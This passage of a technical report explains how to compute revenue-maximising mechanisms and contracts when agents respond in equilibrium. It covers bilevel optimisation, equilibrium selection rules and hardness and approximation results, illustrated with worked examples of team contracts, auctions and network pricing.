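# Computing revenue-maximising mechanisms when agents respond in equilibrium: bilevel optimisation, its hardness and its approximation

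## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

Revenue-maximising mechanism design is the search for the rules that earn the most for whoever sets them, when the participants act in their own interest. An auctioneer faces this problem when setting a reserve price, and a platform faces it when deciding how to split advertising income among the people who post there. The participants react to the rules and to each other, and the behaviour they settle into determines what the rule-setter earns. Finding the best rules by computer therefore means solving a second problem inside the first, which is to work out how the participants will behave under given rules.

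### A firm and two workers

A small example from *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) illustrates most of the difficulty. A firm owns a project worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each of two workers can work, at a personal cost of 0.25, or shirk at no cost. The project fails if neither works, succeeds with probability 0.5 if one works, and succeeds with probability 0.75 if both work. The firm sees only whether the project succeeded, not who worked, so it can promise only a share of the value, paid on success.

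Suppose the firm offers each worker 40% and plans to keep 20%. If both work, each expects 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, which more than covers the cost of 0.25. The workers' payoffs (worker 1's first) are as follows.

| | Worker 2 works | Worker 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 works | 0.05, 0.05 | −0.05, 0.20 |
| Worker 1 shirks | 0.20, −0.05 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other does, each worker does better by shirking. Both shirk, the project fails and the firm earns nothing.

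To get both to work, the firm has to make effort worthwhile for each worker when the other is already working. Effort then raises the chance of success by only 0.25 and costs 0.25, so each worker needs a share of 100%, and the firm would owe 2 on a project worth 1. If the firm pays only one worker, that worker's effort raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.5, so a share of 50% covers its cost. The firm then keeps half of the value with probability 0.5 and expects 0.25. This is the best it can do, so the second worker stays idle.

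### The terms

The firm is the *principal*, the party that commits to the rules first and wants to maximise its own revenue (here, the value of the project less what it pays out). The workers are the *agents*. A *mechanism* m is the set of rules the principal commits to, which specify who gets or pays what as a function of the agents' actions, or of whatever the principal can observe of them. In the example, m is a pair of shares. Once the principal has fixed m, the agents play an ordinary game among themselves, the *induced game* G(m). The table above shows G(m) for m = (0.4, 0.4).

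A *best response* is an action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. An *equilibrium*, in full a pure Nash equilibrium, is a list of actions, one per agent, in which every action is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by deviating alone. "Pure" means that agents do not randomise. Under (0.4, 0.4), both workers shirk in the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer that both work.

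In an *ε-equilibrium*, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Numerical methods work to a tolerance, so they usually return ε-equilibria, and a large ε can overstate what the firm can earn. For example, if each worker gets a 30% share and both work, either could gain 0.175 by shirking, so this is a 0.175-equilibrium. The firm appears to earn 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, but no true equilibrium under any pair of shares gives it more than 0.25.

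### The general problem

Let M be the set of mechanisms open to the principal, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the actions of the n agents, and R(m, x) the principal's revenue. The problem is:

**choose m in M, and x, to maximise R(m, x), subject to x being an equilibrium of G(m).**

Write uᵢ for agent i's payoff, Xᵢ for the actions open to agent i, and x₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else. The constraint then stands for n conditions, one per agent:

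**xᵢ maximises uᵢ(m, x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) over all x′ᵢ in Xᵢ.**

Here x′ᵢ ranges over every alternative action available to the agent. This version optimises over both m and x, so it assumes that agents play the principal's preferred equilibrium when a mechanism induces several.

Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2026), in *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization*, call this a single-leader multi-follower game and remark that the set of equilibria is usually hard to describe. An ordinary constraint, such as m₁ + m₂ ≤ 1, is easy to test: put the numbers in and compare. The equilibrium constraint in the same style reads

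**[the maximum over x′ᵢ of uᵢ(m, x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] − uᵢ(m, x) ≤ 0, for every agent i,**

and the left-hand side contains a maximisation. Anyone who wants to know whether a single candidate (m, x) is even allowed must first solve n optimisation problems. Hence the name *bilevel problem*: an optimisation problem whose constraints require some of the variables to solve another optimisation problem or a game. With two workers who either work or shirk, the inner step is two comparisons. If each worker could take on any subset of 30 tasks, it would be a search through about a billion alternatives per worker, and with a continuous choice of effort the list of alternatives has no end.

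Without the equilibrium constraint, the problem is easy to solve but the answer is poor. In the example, the firm would pay nothing, assume that both agents work, and calculate its revenue as 0.75, which is only an upper bound.

Beck and colleagues show that when agents do not affect each other, as with drivers who each pick the cheapest route through a tolled network without congestion, maximising the sum of the agents' objectives gives their correct responses. The agents can then be treated as a single decision-maker. This fails in the two-worker game. At 40% each, the sum of the payoffs is highest, at 0.15, when exactly one worker works, but in equilibrium neither does.

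### Payoffs with one peak and with two

The difficulty of the inner step depends largely on the shape of each agent's payoff as a function of the agent's own action. A *concave* payoff curves downwards everywhere, like a single hill. If its slope is zero at some action, that action is a best response, and a method that climbs uphill will find it. A *non-concave* payoff can have several local peaks, so an action where the slope is zero may not be a best response.

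Take a supplier whose plant runs well at an output of 1 or 3 and badly anywhere else. The principal pays m per unit, each unit costs the supplier 1 to make, and the payoff from an output x between 0 and 4 is

**u(m, x) = (m − 1)x − (x − 1)²(x − 3)².**

This is a polynomial, as smooth as a function can be. At m = 1 it has two peaks of equal height, at x = 1 and x = 3, with a valley between them. Raising m tilts the curve and lifts the right-hand peak above the left. At m = 1.4 the slope is zero at three points:

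| Output x | Payoff | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.41 | lower peak |
| 1.90 | −0.22 | bottom of the valley |
| 3.05 | 1.21 | higher peak, the best response |

Only the last satisfies the equilibrium constraint. The *first-order approach*, which replaces "the agent plays a best response" with "the slope of the agent's payoff is zero", would admit all three. A supplier already at 1.05 who tries only small changes would also find no improvement.

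### Why the feasible set can break apart

The pairs (m, x) that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. Optimisation methods work best when this set is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because a search can then move directly from a poor point towards a better one. The feasible set of a bilevel problem is often not convex.

In the supplier's case, the best response lies near 1 when m is below 1 and near 3 when m is above 1. At m = 1, both peaks are best responses but nothing between them is. The feasible set therefore has two separate pieces, and no price gets the supplier to produce 2. If each unit is worth 2 to the principal, revenue is (2 − m)x. As the principal lowers the price towards 1, revenue rises steadily, reaching 3 at m = 1 if the supplier picks the higher output, then drops to about 1 as soon as the price falls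 below 1. The best price is therefore at the edge of this drop, where the supplier is indifferent between the two outputs. The 50% share in the two-worker case is also at such an edge.

The principal's feasible set can be disconnected even when every function is linear and both sides want the same thing, as in an example from Beck and colleagues. In this report's notation, the principal picks m between 0 and 2, and the agent picks the largest x that satisfies x ≤ 1 + m and x ≤ 3 − m. The principal also wants x to be large but must keep it at or below 1.5. The agent's response rises from 1 at m = 0 to 2 at m = 1, then falls back to 1 at m = 2, so the principal can choose m only from 0 to 0.5 or from 1.5 to 2. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, list non-convex and disconnected feasible regions among the usual consequences of the leader-and-follower structure.

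The principal's problem can be discontinuous even when both objectives are smooth. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) considers a principal who minimises a cost and a single follower with only three unconstrained variables. It proves that, even with infinitely differentiable objectives, the principal's cost as a function of its own choice can be any lower semicontinuous function with a closed domain. Such a function can have arbitrarily many jumps, provided that its value at each jump is the lower one. The problem is better behaved when the follower's payoff is strongly concave (it curves downwards at no less than some fixed rate), because the response is then unique and typically moves smoothly with m.

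### Where the problem comes from

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the leader and the follower in 1934, as a variation on Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which two equal firms choose their outputs at the same time. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) works through both models. Suppose the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 at zero output and falls by 1 for each unit the two firms produce together. Each firm's profit is concave in its own output, and its best response to a rival output q is (12 − q)/2. In Cournot's equilibrium each firm produces 4 and earns 16.

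Now suppose firm 1 commits first. It knows that firm 2 will respond with (12 − q₁)/2, and substituting that response into its own profit gives 6q₁ − q₁²/2, which depends only on q₁. The leader produces 6, the follower produces 3, and they earn 18 and 9. Moving first raises the leader's profit by 2 and lowers the follower's by 7. The substitution is easy because the follower's response is unique and has a formula, which is rarely true of the problems that people now want to solve by computer.

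The general mathematical form came some forty years later. According to Beck and colleagues, Bracken and McGill first used it in 1973, for a military problem about the cheapest mix of weapons. In 1977 Candler and Norton noticed that the feasible set may be non-convex and disconnected even when all the variables are continuous and all the functions are linear. Related work put equilibrium conditions directly among the constraints, as inequalities in which at least one of each pair of quantities has to be zero. The standard book on this approach is Luo, Pang and Ralph's *Mathematical Programs with Equilibrium Constraints*, published in 1996. More recently, computer scientists have studied how fast the computation of contracts for teams, such as the two-worker case, grows with the number of agents.

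### The vocabulary of hardness

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, a question called P versus NP.

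The class *Σ₂ᵖ* lies one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y …". The mechanism design problem has this form: is there a mechanism and an action profile with revenue of at least K such that, for every agent and every deviation, the agent does not gain by deviating? A proposed mechanism and action profile may be hard to check, because the check covers every deviation. When each agent has only a few actions, the check is short and the question is in NP.

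These classes concern exact answers. A *constant-factor approximation* guarantees the principal a fixed fraction of the best possible revenue. *APX* is the class of optimisation problems that have a polynomial-time constant-factor approximation algorithm. A problem is *APX-hard* if it is at least as hard to approximate as every problem in APX. Unless P = NP, every APX-hard problem has some fraction of the optimum, below 100%, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. A problem is *APX-complete* if it is APX-hard and in APX.

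An *approximation scheme* gets within a factor 1 − ε of the optimum for every ε above zero. The three kinds differ in how the running time may grow as ε shrinks. The step counts below are for typical running times with an input of size n = 100.

| Scheme | Typical running time | Steps at ε = 0.1 | Steps at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTAS (polynomial-time) | n^(1/ε) | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| EPTAS (efficient) | 2^(1/ε) × n² | 10⁷ | 10³⁴ |
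| FPTAS (fully polynomial-time) | (n/ε)² | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |

In practice, an FPTAS is often usable, whereas a PTAS may show only that good approximation is possible in polynomial time. The ε in these schemes bounds the revenue the principal loses, while the ε of an ε-equilibrium bounds what an agent could gain by deviating. A computed mechanism can have both kinds of error.

All of these grades turn up in the two-worker case once it has n workers. Let f(S) be the probability of success when the team S works, and fᵢ(S) the part of it that would be lost if worker i stopped. The cheapest way to keep the team working is to give each member the share cᵢ/fᵢ(S), where cᵢ is that worker's cost, and the firm's revenue is then

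**g(S) = (1 − the sum over i in S of cᵢ/fᵢ(S)) × f(S).**

The remaining problem is to choose among 2ⁿ possible teams. If the workers' contributions to f add up, Dütting and colleagues show that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard but that an FPTAS exists. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, also obtain an FPTAS when workers fall into groups and only the best few in each group count. For general weighted matroid rank functions, which allow other rules for whose contributions count together, they obtain an EPTAS and prove that no FPTAS exists. If f is instead the value of the best assignment of workers to jobs, the problem is APX-complete. Computing f is still easy, but one worker's departure can set off a chain of reassignments, so the share a worker must receive depends on the whole team.

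## Deciding which equilibrium the principal may count on

The formula g(S) gives the firm's revenue from a team S when everyone in S works. The shares behind it may also support equilibria in which fewer people work and the firm earns less. Since a mechanism with several equilibria can have several possible revenues, identifying the best mechanism requires a *selection rule* that specifies which equilibrium to use.

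### One contract, two equilibria

The firm again has two workers and a project worth 1, but now each worker's effort adds more when the other also works. The project fails if nobody works, succeeds with probability 0.2 if one works, and succeeds with probability 0.8 if both do. Working costs each of them 0.12. When one works, the other can raise the chance of success by 0.6 by working too, so a share of 0.12/0.6 = 0.2 just covers the cost. If the firm promises each worker a share of 0.2, the payoffs are as follows.

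| | Worker 2 works | Worker 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 works | 0.04, 0.04 | −0.08, 0.04 |
| Worker 1 shirks | 0.04, −0.08 | 0, 0 |

If both work, neither gains by stopping, and the firm earns (1 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.48. Neither working is also an equilibrium, because a worker who starts alone loses 0.08, and the firm then earns 0.

To remove the bad equilibrium, the firm has to make one worker willing to work even if the other does not. Working alone raises the chance of success by only 0.2, so that worker needs a share above 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. The other worker can then rely on him, so she needs a share just above 0.2. With shares of 0.6 + δ and 0.2 + δ, "both work" is the only equilibrium, and the firm earns (0.2 − 2δ) × 0.8 = 0.16 − 1.6δ. Paying only one worker would guarantee the firm less than 0.08.

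The firm can get as close to 0.16 as it likes by shrinking δ, but no contract guarantees exactly 0.16. Uniqueness requires shares strictly above 0.6 and 0.2. If δ is zero, the worker who should start alone gets a share of exactly 0.6 and is indifferent, so "nobody works" is an equilibrium again and the guarantee falls to 0.

The 0.48 does not have this problem, and *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) shows why. The contracts that support a given action profile are defined by weak inequalities, so the set includes its boundary and contains a cheapest contract. There are finitely many profiles, so one of these cheapest contracts is the best overall. The same asymmetry holds for bilevel problems generally. Bolte and colleagues show that when the follower's options form a closed and bounded set and both objectives are continuous, a principal who counts on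 the best response gets the better value at every jump, while one who fears the worst response gets the worse value.

### The rules and what speaks for them

Write E(m) for the set of equilibria under mechanism m. The two standard rules are:

**optimistic: maximise over m the highest R(m, x) among x in E(m);**

**pessimistic: maximise over m the lowest R(m, x) among x in E(m).**

Both formulas need care when E(m) is empty, which can happen. For example, if one agent wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, no pure equilibrium exists. By the usual convention, the lowest value in an empty set is plus infinity, so the pessimistic formula, read literally, ranks a mechanism without any equilibrium above every mechanism that has one. The principal has to exclude such mechanisms explicitly. Dütting and colleagues prove that every team contract that pays shares of success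 has at least one pure equilibrium, so the problem does not arise for those contracts.

Under the optimistic rule, the principal announces a contract and recommends an action to each agent. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines the optimal contract this way and treats finding the principal's best equilibrium under a fixed contract as a separate, sometimes hard, problem. The argument for the rule is that an agent who expects the others to follow the recommendation has no reason to deviate. The rule also lets the principal's problem be written as a single maximisation over m and x. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) describes a milder form of this optimism as standard even with one agent, who is assumed to break ties in the principal's favour.

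Communication among the agents can strengthen the case for counting on the good equilibrium. In the example, both workers prefer that equilibrium, which gives each 0.04 rather than 0, so they have reason to settle on it if they talk beforehand. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) uses communication to justify ruling out any equilibrium that leaves every agent worse off than another would. Its main analysis lets the principal choose her favourite equilibrium. An appendix repeats the analysis with equilibrium selection less favourable to her, and the best contract is still nonlinear.

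The optimistic optimum can be fragile, though. At 0.2 each, a worker gains nothing by working even if the colleague works, since he gets 0.04 either way, and he loses 0.08 if the colleague shirks. The slightest doubt is enough to make him shirk. Larger shares buy some tolerance for doubt:

| Share promised to each | Probability a worker must put on the colleague working | Revenue if both work |
|---|---|---|
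| 0.20 | 100% | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 25% | 0.16 |

At 0.4 each, the firm pays as much as it does with 0.6 and 0.2, and "nobody works" is still an equilibrium.

The pessimistic rule needs no assumption about what the workers expect of each other, so it is the natural choice for a principal who can't coordinate them or who needs a guarantee. But the principal gives up the difference between 0.48 and 0.16 to guard against a failure that may be unlikely, and an optimum may not exist under this rule.

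A principal may also start from a required type of equilibrium, such as "everyone takes part", and look for the cheapest mechanism that delivers it. This suits a principal who has a reason outside the revenue formula, such as running a network that is useless to its members unless all of them join. *Partial implementation* requires the target to be one of the equilibria, and *full implementation* requires it to be the only one. Full implementation adds what *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) calls an equilibrium-breaking constraint, which requires the principal to rule out every other outcome as well as support the desired one. The required equilibrium can also cost more than it is worth, as in the two-worker example of the previous section, where "both work" would have cost the firm 2 on a project worth 1.

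Requirements such as fairness raise the selection question again. *Fair Team Contracts* (2025) tests a contract by swapping the shares of two team members, which creates a new game. Its definition requires only that some equilibrium of that game pass the test. If each worker adds less as the team grows, the new game has a single equilibrium, so the choice of equilibrium doesn't matter. For broader classes of projects the definition is optimistic, because other equilibria may fail the test.

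Finally, the principal may accept an ε-equilibrium, which raises optimistic revenue but lowers guaranteed revenue. With ε = 0.01, the firm can sustain "both work" with shares of about 0.183 each, and its optimistic revenue rises from 0.48 to 0.507. To make "both work" the only ε-equilibrium, it needs shares above 0.65 and 0.217, and the guarantee falls from 0.16 to 0.107. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) avoids choosing between the two rules by selecting the ε-equilibrium of maximum entropy, roughly the most random behaviour that leaves no agent more than ε to gain by deviating. Each mechanism has exactly one, so revenue is well defined, but nothing ensures that real agents would behave that way.

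### What it costs to rule out the bad equilibrium

The unequal shares of 0.6 and 0.2 for identical workers are an instance of a general result. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) proves that the best contract that guarantees effort pays identical agents all different amounts if and only if the technology has increasing returns to scale. This contract puts the agents in some order and pays each just enough that he will work if those before him work and those after him do not.

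*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) applies the recipe to investors. A firm raises 1 unit of capital from a small investor and 2 from a large one, and each could earn 10% elsewhere. The project succeeds with probability x/3 if x units come in, and the firm pays returns only on success. If each investor trusted the other to invest, the firm could pay both 10%, at a cost of 0.30. To guarantee that both invest, it pays the large investor 15%, enough for him to invest even if the small one does not, and the small one 10%, at a cost of 0.40. Making the small investor the one willing to invest alone would cost 0.50, since he would need 30%.

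This problem does not arise when agents are substitutes, meaning that each gains less from taking part as more of the others do. A payment that makes an agent indifferent when everyone else takes part is then more than enough when fewer do, and Halac shows that guaranteeing full participation costs only slightly more. The 50% share in the previous section's example also needs a slight increase, because at exactly 50% the worker is indifferent. A principal who computes an optimistic optimum should therefore check whether it relies on favourable tie-breaking, which costs almost nothing to secure, or on coordination, whose failure cost the firm here two-thirds of its revenue.

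In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) found a cheaper guarantee for a firm that can keep pay secret. It works as follows in the two-worker example.

1. The firm draws a number k from 1 to 10 at random, then gives k to one worker and k + 1 to the other, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. Each worker learns only his own number.
2. The firm promises just over 0.6 to a worker with number 1, just over 0.2 to a worker with number 11, and just over 0.3 to anyone in between.
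3. A worker with number 1 works whatever the colleague does.
4. A worker with number 2 knows that the colleague holds 1 or 3, with equal probability. Number 1 works. Even if number 3 shirks, working raises the expected chance of success by 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and 0.3 × 0.4 covers the cost of 0.12.
5. So number 2 works, and by the same reasoning so does number 3, and so on up to 11.

The promised shares add up to about 0.62 on average, so the firm earns about 0.30. With more numbers in the draw, revenue approaches 0.32, double what it is with public contracts, and both workers nearly always receive the same share. If the workers can show each other their contracts, the firm can do no better than with public ones.

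The premium also depends on what the principal can observe. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a scheme from the Russian literature for cases where each agent's pay can depend on the observed actions of the others. The scheme makes the desired actions dominant for every agent, without discrimination and with arbitrarily small bonuses.

Changing the solution concept can also remove the premium. Yuan (2025) achieves the lowest possible payment with equal, public bonuses, but the guarantee covers the outcomes that survive when agents repeatedly discard weakly dominated strategies, rather than every Nash equilibrium.

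Some selection rules fall between optimism and pessimism. Many of these games have a *potential*, a single score that goes up whenever an agent makes a move that benefits him. The profile with the highest score is an equilibrium, and one can assume that agents play it. In the two-worker example, that profile is "both work" once each share exceeds 0.3, which is also the point at which a worker will work if he thinks his colleague is as likely to work as not. When payments depend on taking part rather than on joint success, this intermediate rule may save the principal nothing compared with pessimism. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* identifies one scheme that is optimal under every selection rule more pessimistic than potential maximisation, across a large class of such games.

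### How far apart the best and worst equilibria can be

The answer depends on how the agents' contributions combine. Suppose first that the success probability is *submodular*, meaning that an action adds less the more the agents already do. Dütting and colleagues (2024) give a polynomial-time algorithm for this case. It finds a contract under which every equilibrium earns the principal at least a constant fraction of what the best equilibrium of the best contract would earn. Their main tool, the Doubling Lemma, starts from a contract and a set of actions S from which no agent gains by dropping any of his own. If the principal doubles every agent's share and adds a small positive amount to it, every equilibrium of the new contract has a success probability at least half that of S.

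In the new equilibrium, an agent leaves out actions in S only if they aren't worth their cost at the doubled share, though they were worth it within S at the old share. The missing actions would therefore add at most half as much to the new equilibrium as they added within S. Summed over all agents, they account for at most half of f(S), so the actions agents do take must supply the rest. If the old shares added up to at most a quarter, the principal still keeps about half of the value after doubling, and earns about f(S)/4 in every equilibrium. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to outcomes in which agents' random choices are correlated, as they may be when agents learn by repeated play.

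The guarantee breaks down for *XOS* functions, which are the maximum of several additive functions. The 2024 paper gives an example with n workers, shown here for n = 100. One worker alone succeeds with probability 0.02, and k workers together, for k of 2 or more, succeed with probability k/100. Each worker's cost is 0.00005. Giving each worker a 0.005 share of the value supports an equilibrium in which everyone works, and the firm keeps half the value and earns 0.5. But every contract also has an equilibrium in which at most one person works, and the firm earns at most 0.02. A second worker would not raise the probability of success, so no share makes his effort worthwhile, while the lone worker keeps working because the probability would fall to zero if he stopped. With n workers the two revenues are 1/2 and at most 2/n, so their ratio grows without limit as n increases.

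Complementary workers can be just as bad. If the probability of success with one worker in the two-worker example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, with all else unchanged, the optimistic revenue rises to about 0.53. A worker who shirks now gains less from the colleague's effort, so a share of 0.171 is enough. But the guarantee falls to zero. A worker would start alone only for a share above 1.2, which is more than the project is worth, so "nobody works" remains an equilibrium under every public contract that leaves the firm a profit. Secret pay would solve the firm's problem here, because the firm would owe such a large share only in rare draws.

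### What has to accompany a revenue figure

The revenue from the two workers could correctly be reported as 0.48, 0.32 or 0.16, depending on the selection rule, so a paper has to state the rule it uses for the contract and the rule it uses for the benchmark. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (2026) computes, for submodular projects, "a contract and an equilibrium team" that together earn at least about 43% of the optimum. The guarantee covers only that pair, so a firm that posts the contract and ends up with a different team can't rely on it. The constant-factor result of Dütting and colleagues (2024) covers every equilibrium of the computed contract and compares it with the best equilibrium of any contract, which makes it a stronger kind of guarantee even where the constant is smaller. In the two-worker example, a contract that guarantees nearly 0.16 is nearly optimal by the pessimistic benchmark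 but guarantees only about a third of the optimistic one.

The paper also has to give the equilibrium concept and the tolerance ε, since a tolerance of 0.01 changed the guarantee in the example by a third. It should specify what each agent knows about the others' pay and which actions the principal can observe. If the reported figure is a limit that no contract attains, the paper should also give the margin it used. In the example, the firm's guarantee is 0.152 with δ = 0.005.

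## Removing the inner game where that is possible

In the two-worker problem, a short calculation gave the cheapest shares for any given team, so the firm only had to choose the team, not search over pairs of shares. Many problems reduce to an ordinary optimisation in a similar way. Such a reduction is worth looking for before trying a bilevel method, because ordinary problems have reliable solvers and, if the problem is linear or concave, a solver can also prove that its answer is optimal. The reductions below start from the optimistic rule.

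### Asking agents what they know

So far, the principal has known every agent's payoff. In an auction, each bidder usually knows what the item is worth to him, while the auctioneer knows only how likely each value is. An agent's private information is his *type*, and his strategy is now a plan with one action for each type he might have. The plans form a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium* if no agent, whatever his type, can raise his expected payoff by changing his action, given the others' plans.

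In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the rival bids half her value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with value v earns 2b(v − b) on average. This is largest at b = v/2, so bidding half one's value is an equilibrium. The seller then receives half the higher value, which averages 1/3.

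Now suppose the seller asks each bidder for his value and promises to enter a bid of half that amount for him. A bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and expects r(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. Honesty is a best response, and the seller still earns 1/3. The *revelation principle* generalises this:

1. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, in which agent i plays the action sᵢ(t) when his type is t.
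2. Build a new mechanism that asks each agent for his type. When agent i reports r, the principal carries out sᵢ(r) for him and then applies the old rules.
3. If the others report honestly, an agent of type t who reports r gets what he would have got in the old mechanism by playing sᵢ(r).
4. In the old equilibrium he could have played sᵢ(r) and did no better with it than with sᵢ(t). Honesty is therefore a best response, and the principal's revenue is the same as before.

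The principal thus loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. The inner game is still there, but the principal knows its solution in advance and only has to make sure that nobody wants to lie:

**the expected payoff of type t from reporting t ≥ the expected payoff of type t from reporting r, for every agent and every pair of types t and r.**

If there are finitely many types, finding the revenue-maximising mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium is a linear program. The unknowns are the probability of each outcome and the payment from each agent, for every combination of reports. Revenue and expected payoffs are linear in these unknowns because the type probabilities are given. With one item, three bidders and ten possible values per bidder, there are 1,000 combinations of reports, 6,000 unknowns and 270 honesty constraints, which is a small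 problem for a modern solver.

For a single item and independent values, Roger Myerson found the solution in closed form in 1981. In the uniform case, let Q(v) be the chance that a bidder with value v wins, and U(v) his expected payoff. If he reports r instead, he expects U(r) + (v − r)Q(r), so honest reporting requires U(v) ≥ U(r) + (v − r)Q(r) for every v and r. Exchanging v and r gives a second inequality, and together they imply that U rises at the rate Q(v). Raising Q(v) therefore raises the payoff of every bidder with a value above v, and these make up a fraction 1 − v of all bidders. The seller collects vQ(v) from a bidder with value v but gives up (1 − v)Q(v) to those with higher values, which leaves (2v − 1)Q(v).

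The factor 2v − 1 is the bidder's *virtual value*. Revenue is the average virtual value of whoever gets the item, so the seller should sell to the higher bidder if his value is at least 1/2 and otherwise keep the item. The higher of two uniform values has density 2z, so the expected revenue is the integral of (2z − 1) × 2z from 1/2 to 1, which is **5/12, or about 0.417**. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu et al., 2026) uses this case as a benchmark and notes that a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the higher of the losing bid and a reserve of 0.5, achieves this revenue, as does a first-price auction with the same reserve.

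Truthful reporting may not be a mechanism's only equilibrium. In the second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5, suppose bidder 1 bids 1 whenever his value is at least 0.5, and bidder 2 bids exactly 0.5 whenever hers is. Bidder 2 could beat a bid of 1 only by paying 1, so neither gains by deviating. The seller collects 0.5 with probability 3/4, for an expected revenue of 0.375. A principal who wants to rule out such equilibria has to add constraints that the revelation principle does not provide.

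### Pricing a chosen outcome

When the principal knows the agents' payoffs but cannot see their actions, it can choose the behaviour it wants and compute the lowest payments that support it in equilibrium. To get a team S to work, it pays each worker i in S the share cᵢ/fᵢ(S) from the first section, where fᵢ(S) is the drop in the chance of success if worker i stops.

A worker's minimum share does not depend on anyone else's share, so the firm can lower each share to its minimum without affecting whether the others work. Workers outside S get a share of zero and have no reason to work. Dütting and colleagues show that the firm then only has to maximise the revenue g(S) over sets S, with no equilibrium constraint.

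Suppose three workers add 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15 to the chance of success, independently of each other, at costs of 0.15, 0.075 and 0.015. The minimum shares are 30%, 25% and 10%.

| Team | Chance of success | Shares paid | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.350 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 55% | 0.360 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.65 | 40% | 0.390 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.45 | 35% | 0.293 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 65% | 0.333 |

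The firm leaves out worker 2, who contributes twice as much as worker 3, because his 25% share would also apply to everything the others produce. With three workers, the firm can compare every possible team in a table. With many, it needs an algorithm that searches over teams without listing them all. This search can be hard. Feldman and colleagues construct projects in which the only profitable teams consist of one hidden group plus a single extra worker.

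The same approach works when agents have more than two actions and the project has more than two outcomes. For a fixed action profile, each agent's expected pay is linear in the payments the principal attaches to the outcomes, and there is one inequality for each alternative action. The principal can therefore find the cheapest payments for each profile by solving a linear program, then keep the best contract. Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Contract Design Beyond Binary Actions*, point out that this takes polynomial time if the input lists the outcome probabilities for every profile. That list is exponentially long in the number of agents, so the result is useful mainly for small teams.

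The formula cᵢ/fᵢ(S) accounts only for the possibility that an agent stops working. An agent with several tasks can also swap one for another. In an example from the 2024 paper by Dütting and colleagues, one agent can do task 1 at a cost of 0.10, which gives a success probability of 7/16, or task 2 at a cost of 0.24, which gives 3/4. If the principal wants the agent to do only task 2, the formula gives a share of 0.24/0.75 = 32%. At that share the agent's expected payoff, net of cost, is zero from task 2 but 0.04 from task 1, so he switches to task 1. To prevent this, the principal has to pay a share of (0.24 − 0.10)/(3/4 − 7/16) = 44.8%, and keeps 0.414 in expectation rather than the 0.51 implied by the formula.

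### Solving for the prices

Sometimes the agents' equilibrium conditions are equations that the principal can solve backwards, for the mechanism instead of the behaviour. Suppose a seller charges two buyers individual prices p₁ and p₂ per unit, and each enjoys the good more when the other uses it. Buyer i's payoff from buying xᵢ is

**xᵢ(1 + 0.5xⱼ − pᵢ) − xᵢ².**

This is concave in xᵢ, so a positive purchase is a best response exactly when the slope is zero, which means 1 + 0.5xⱼ − pᵢ − 2xᵢ = 0. A bilevel method would solve these two equations for x₁ and x₂ at each candidate pair of prices. It is easier to read them the other way round:

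**pᵢ = 1 + 0.5xⱼ − 2xᵢ.**

Each pair of positive purchases now has exactly one pair of prices that supports it. The seller can choose the purchases and let the equations supply the prices. Substituting into p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ gives

**x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − 2x₁² − 2x₂²,**

an ordinary concave function. Setting its slopes to zero gives 1 + x₂ − 4x₁ = 0 and 1 + x₁ − 4x₂ = 0, so x₁ = x₂ = 1/3. The prices are 1 + 1/6 − 2/3 = 1/2, and revenue is 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. At these prices the equilibrium is also unique, so the seller does not depend on a favourable selection.

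Cai, Zhang and Wai (2024), in *Optimal Pricing for Linear-Quadratic Games with Nonlinear Interaction Between Agents*, prove a general version for any number of buyers on a network. Buyer i's payoff is

**xᵢ(aᵢ + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) − pᵢ) − bᵢxᵢ²,**

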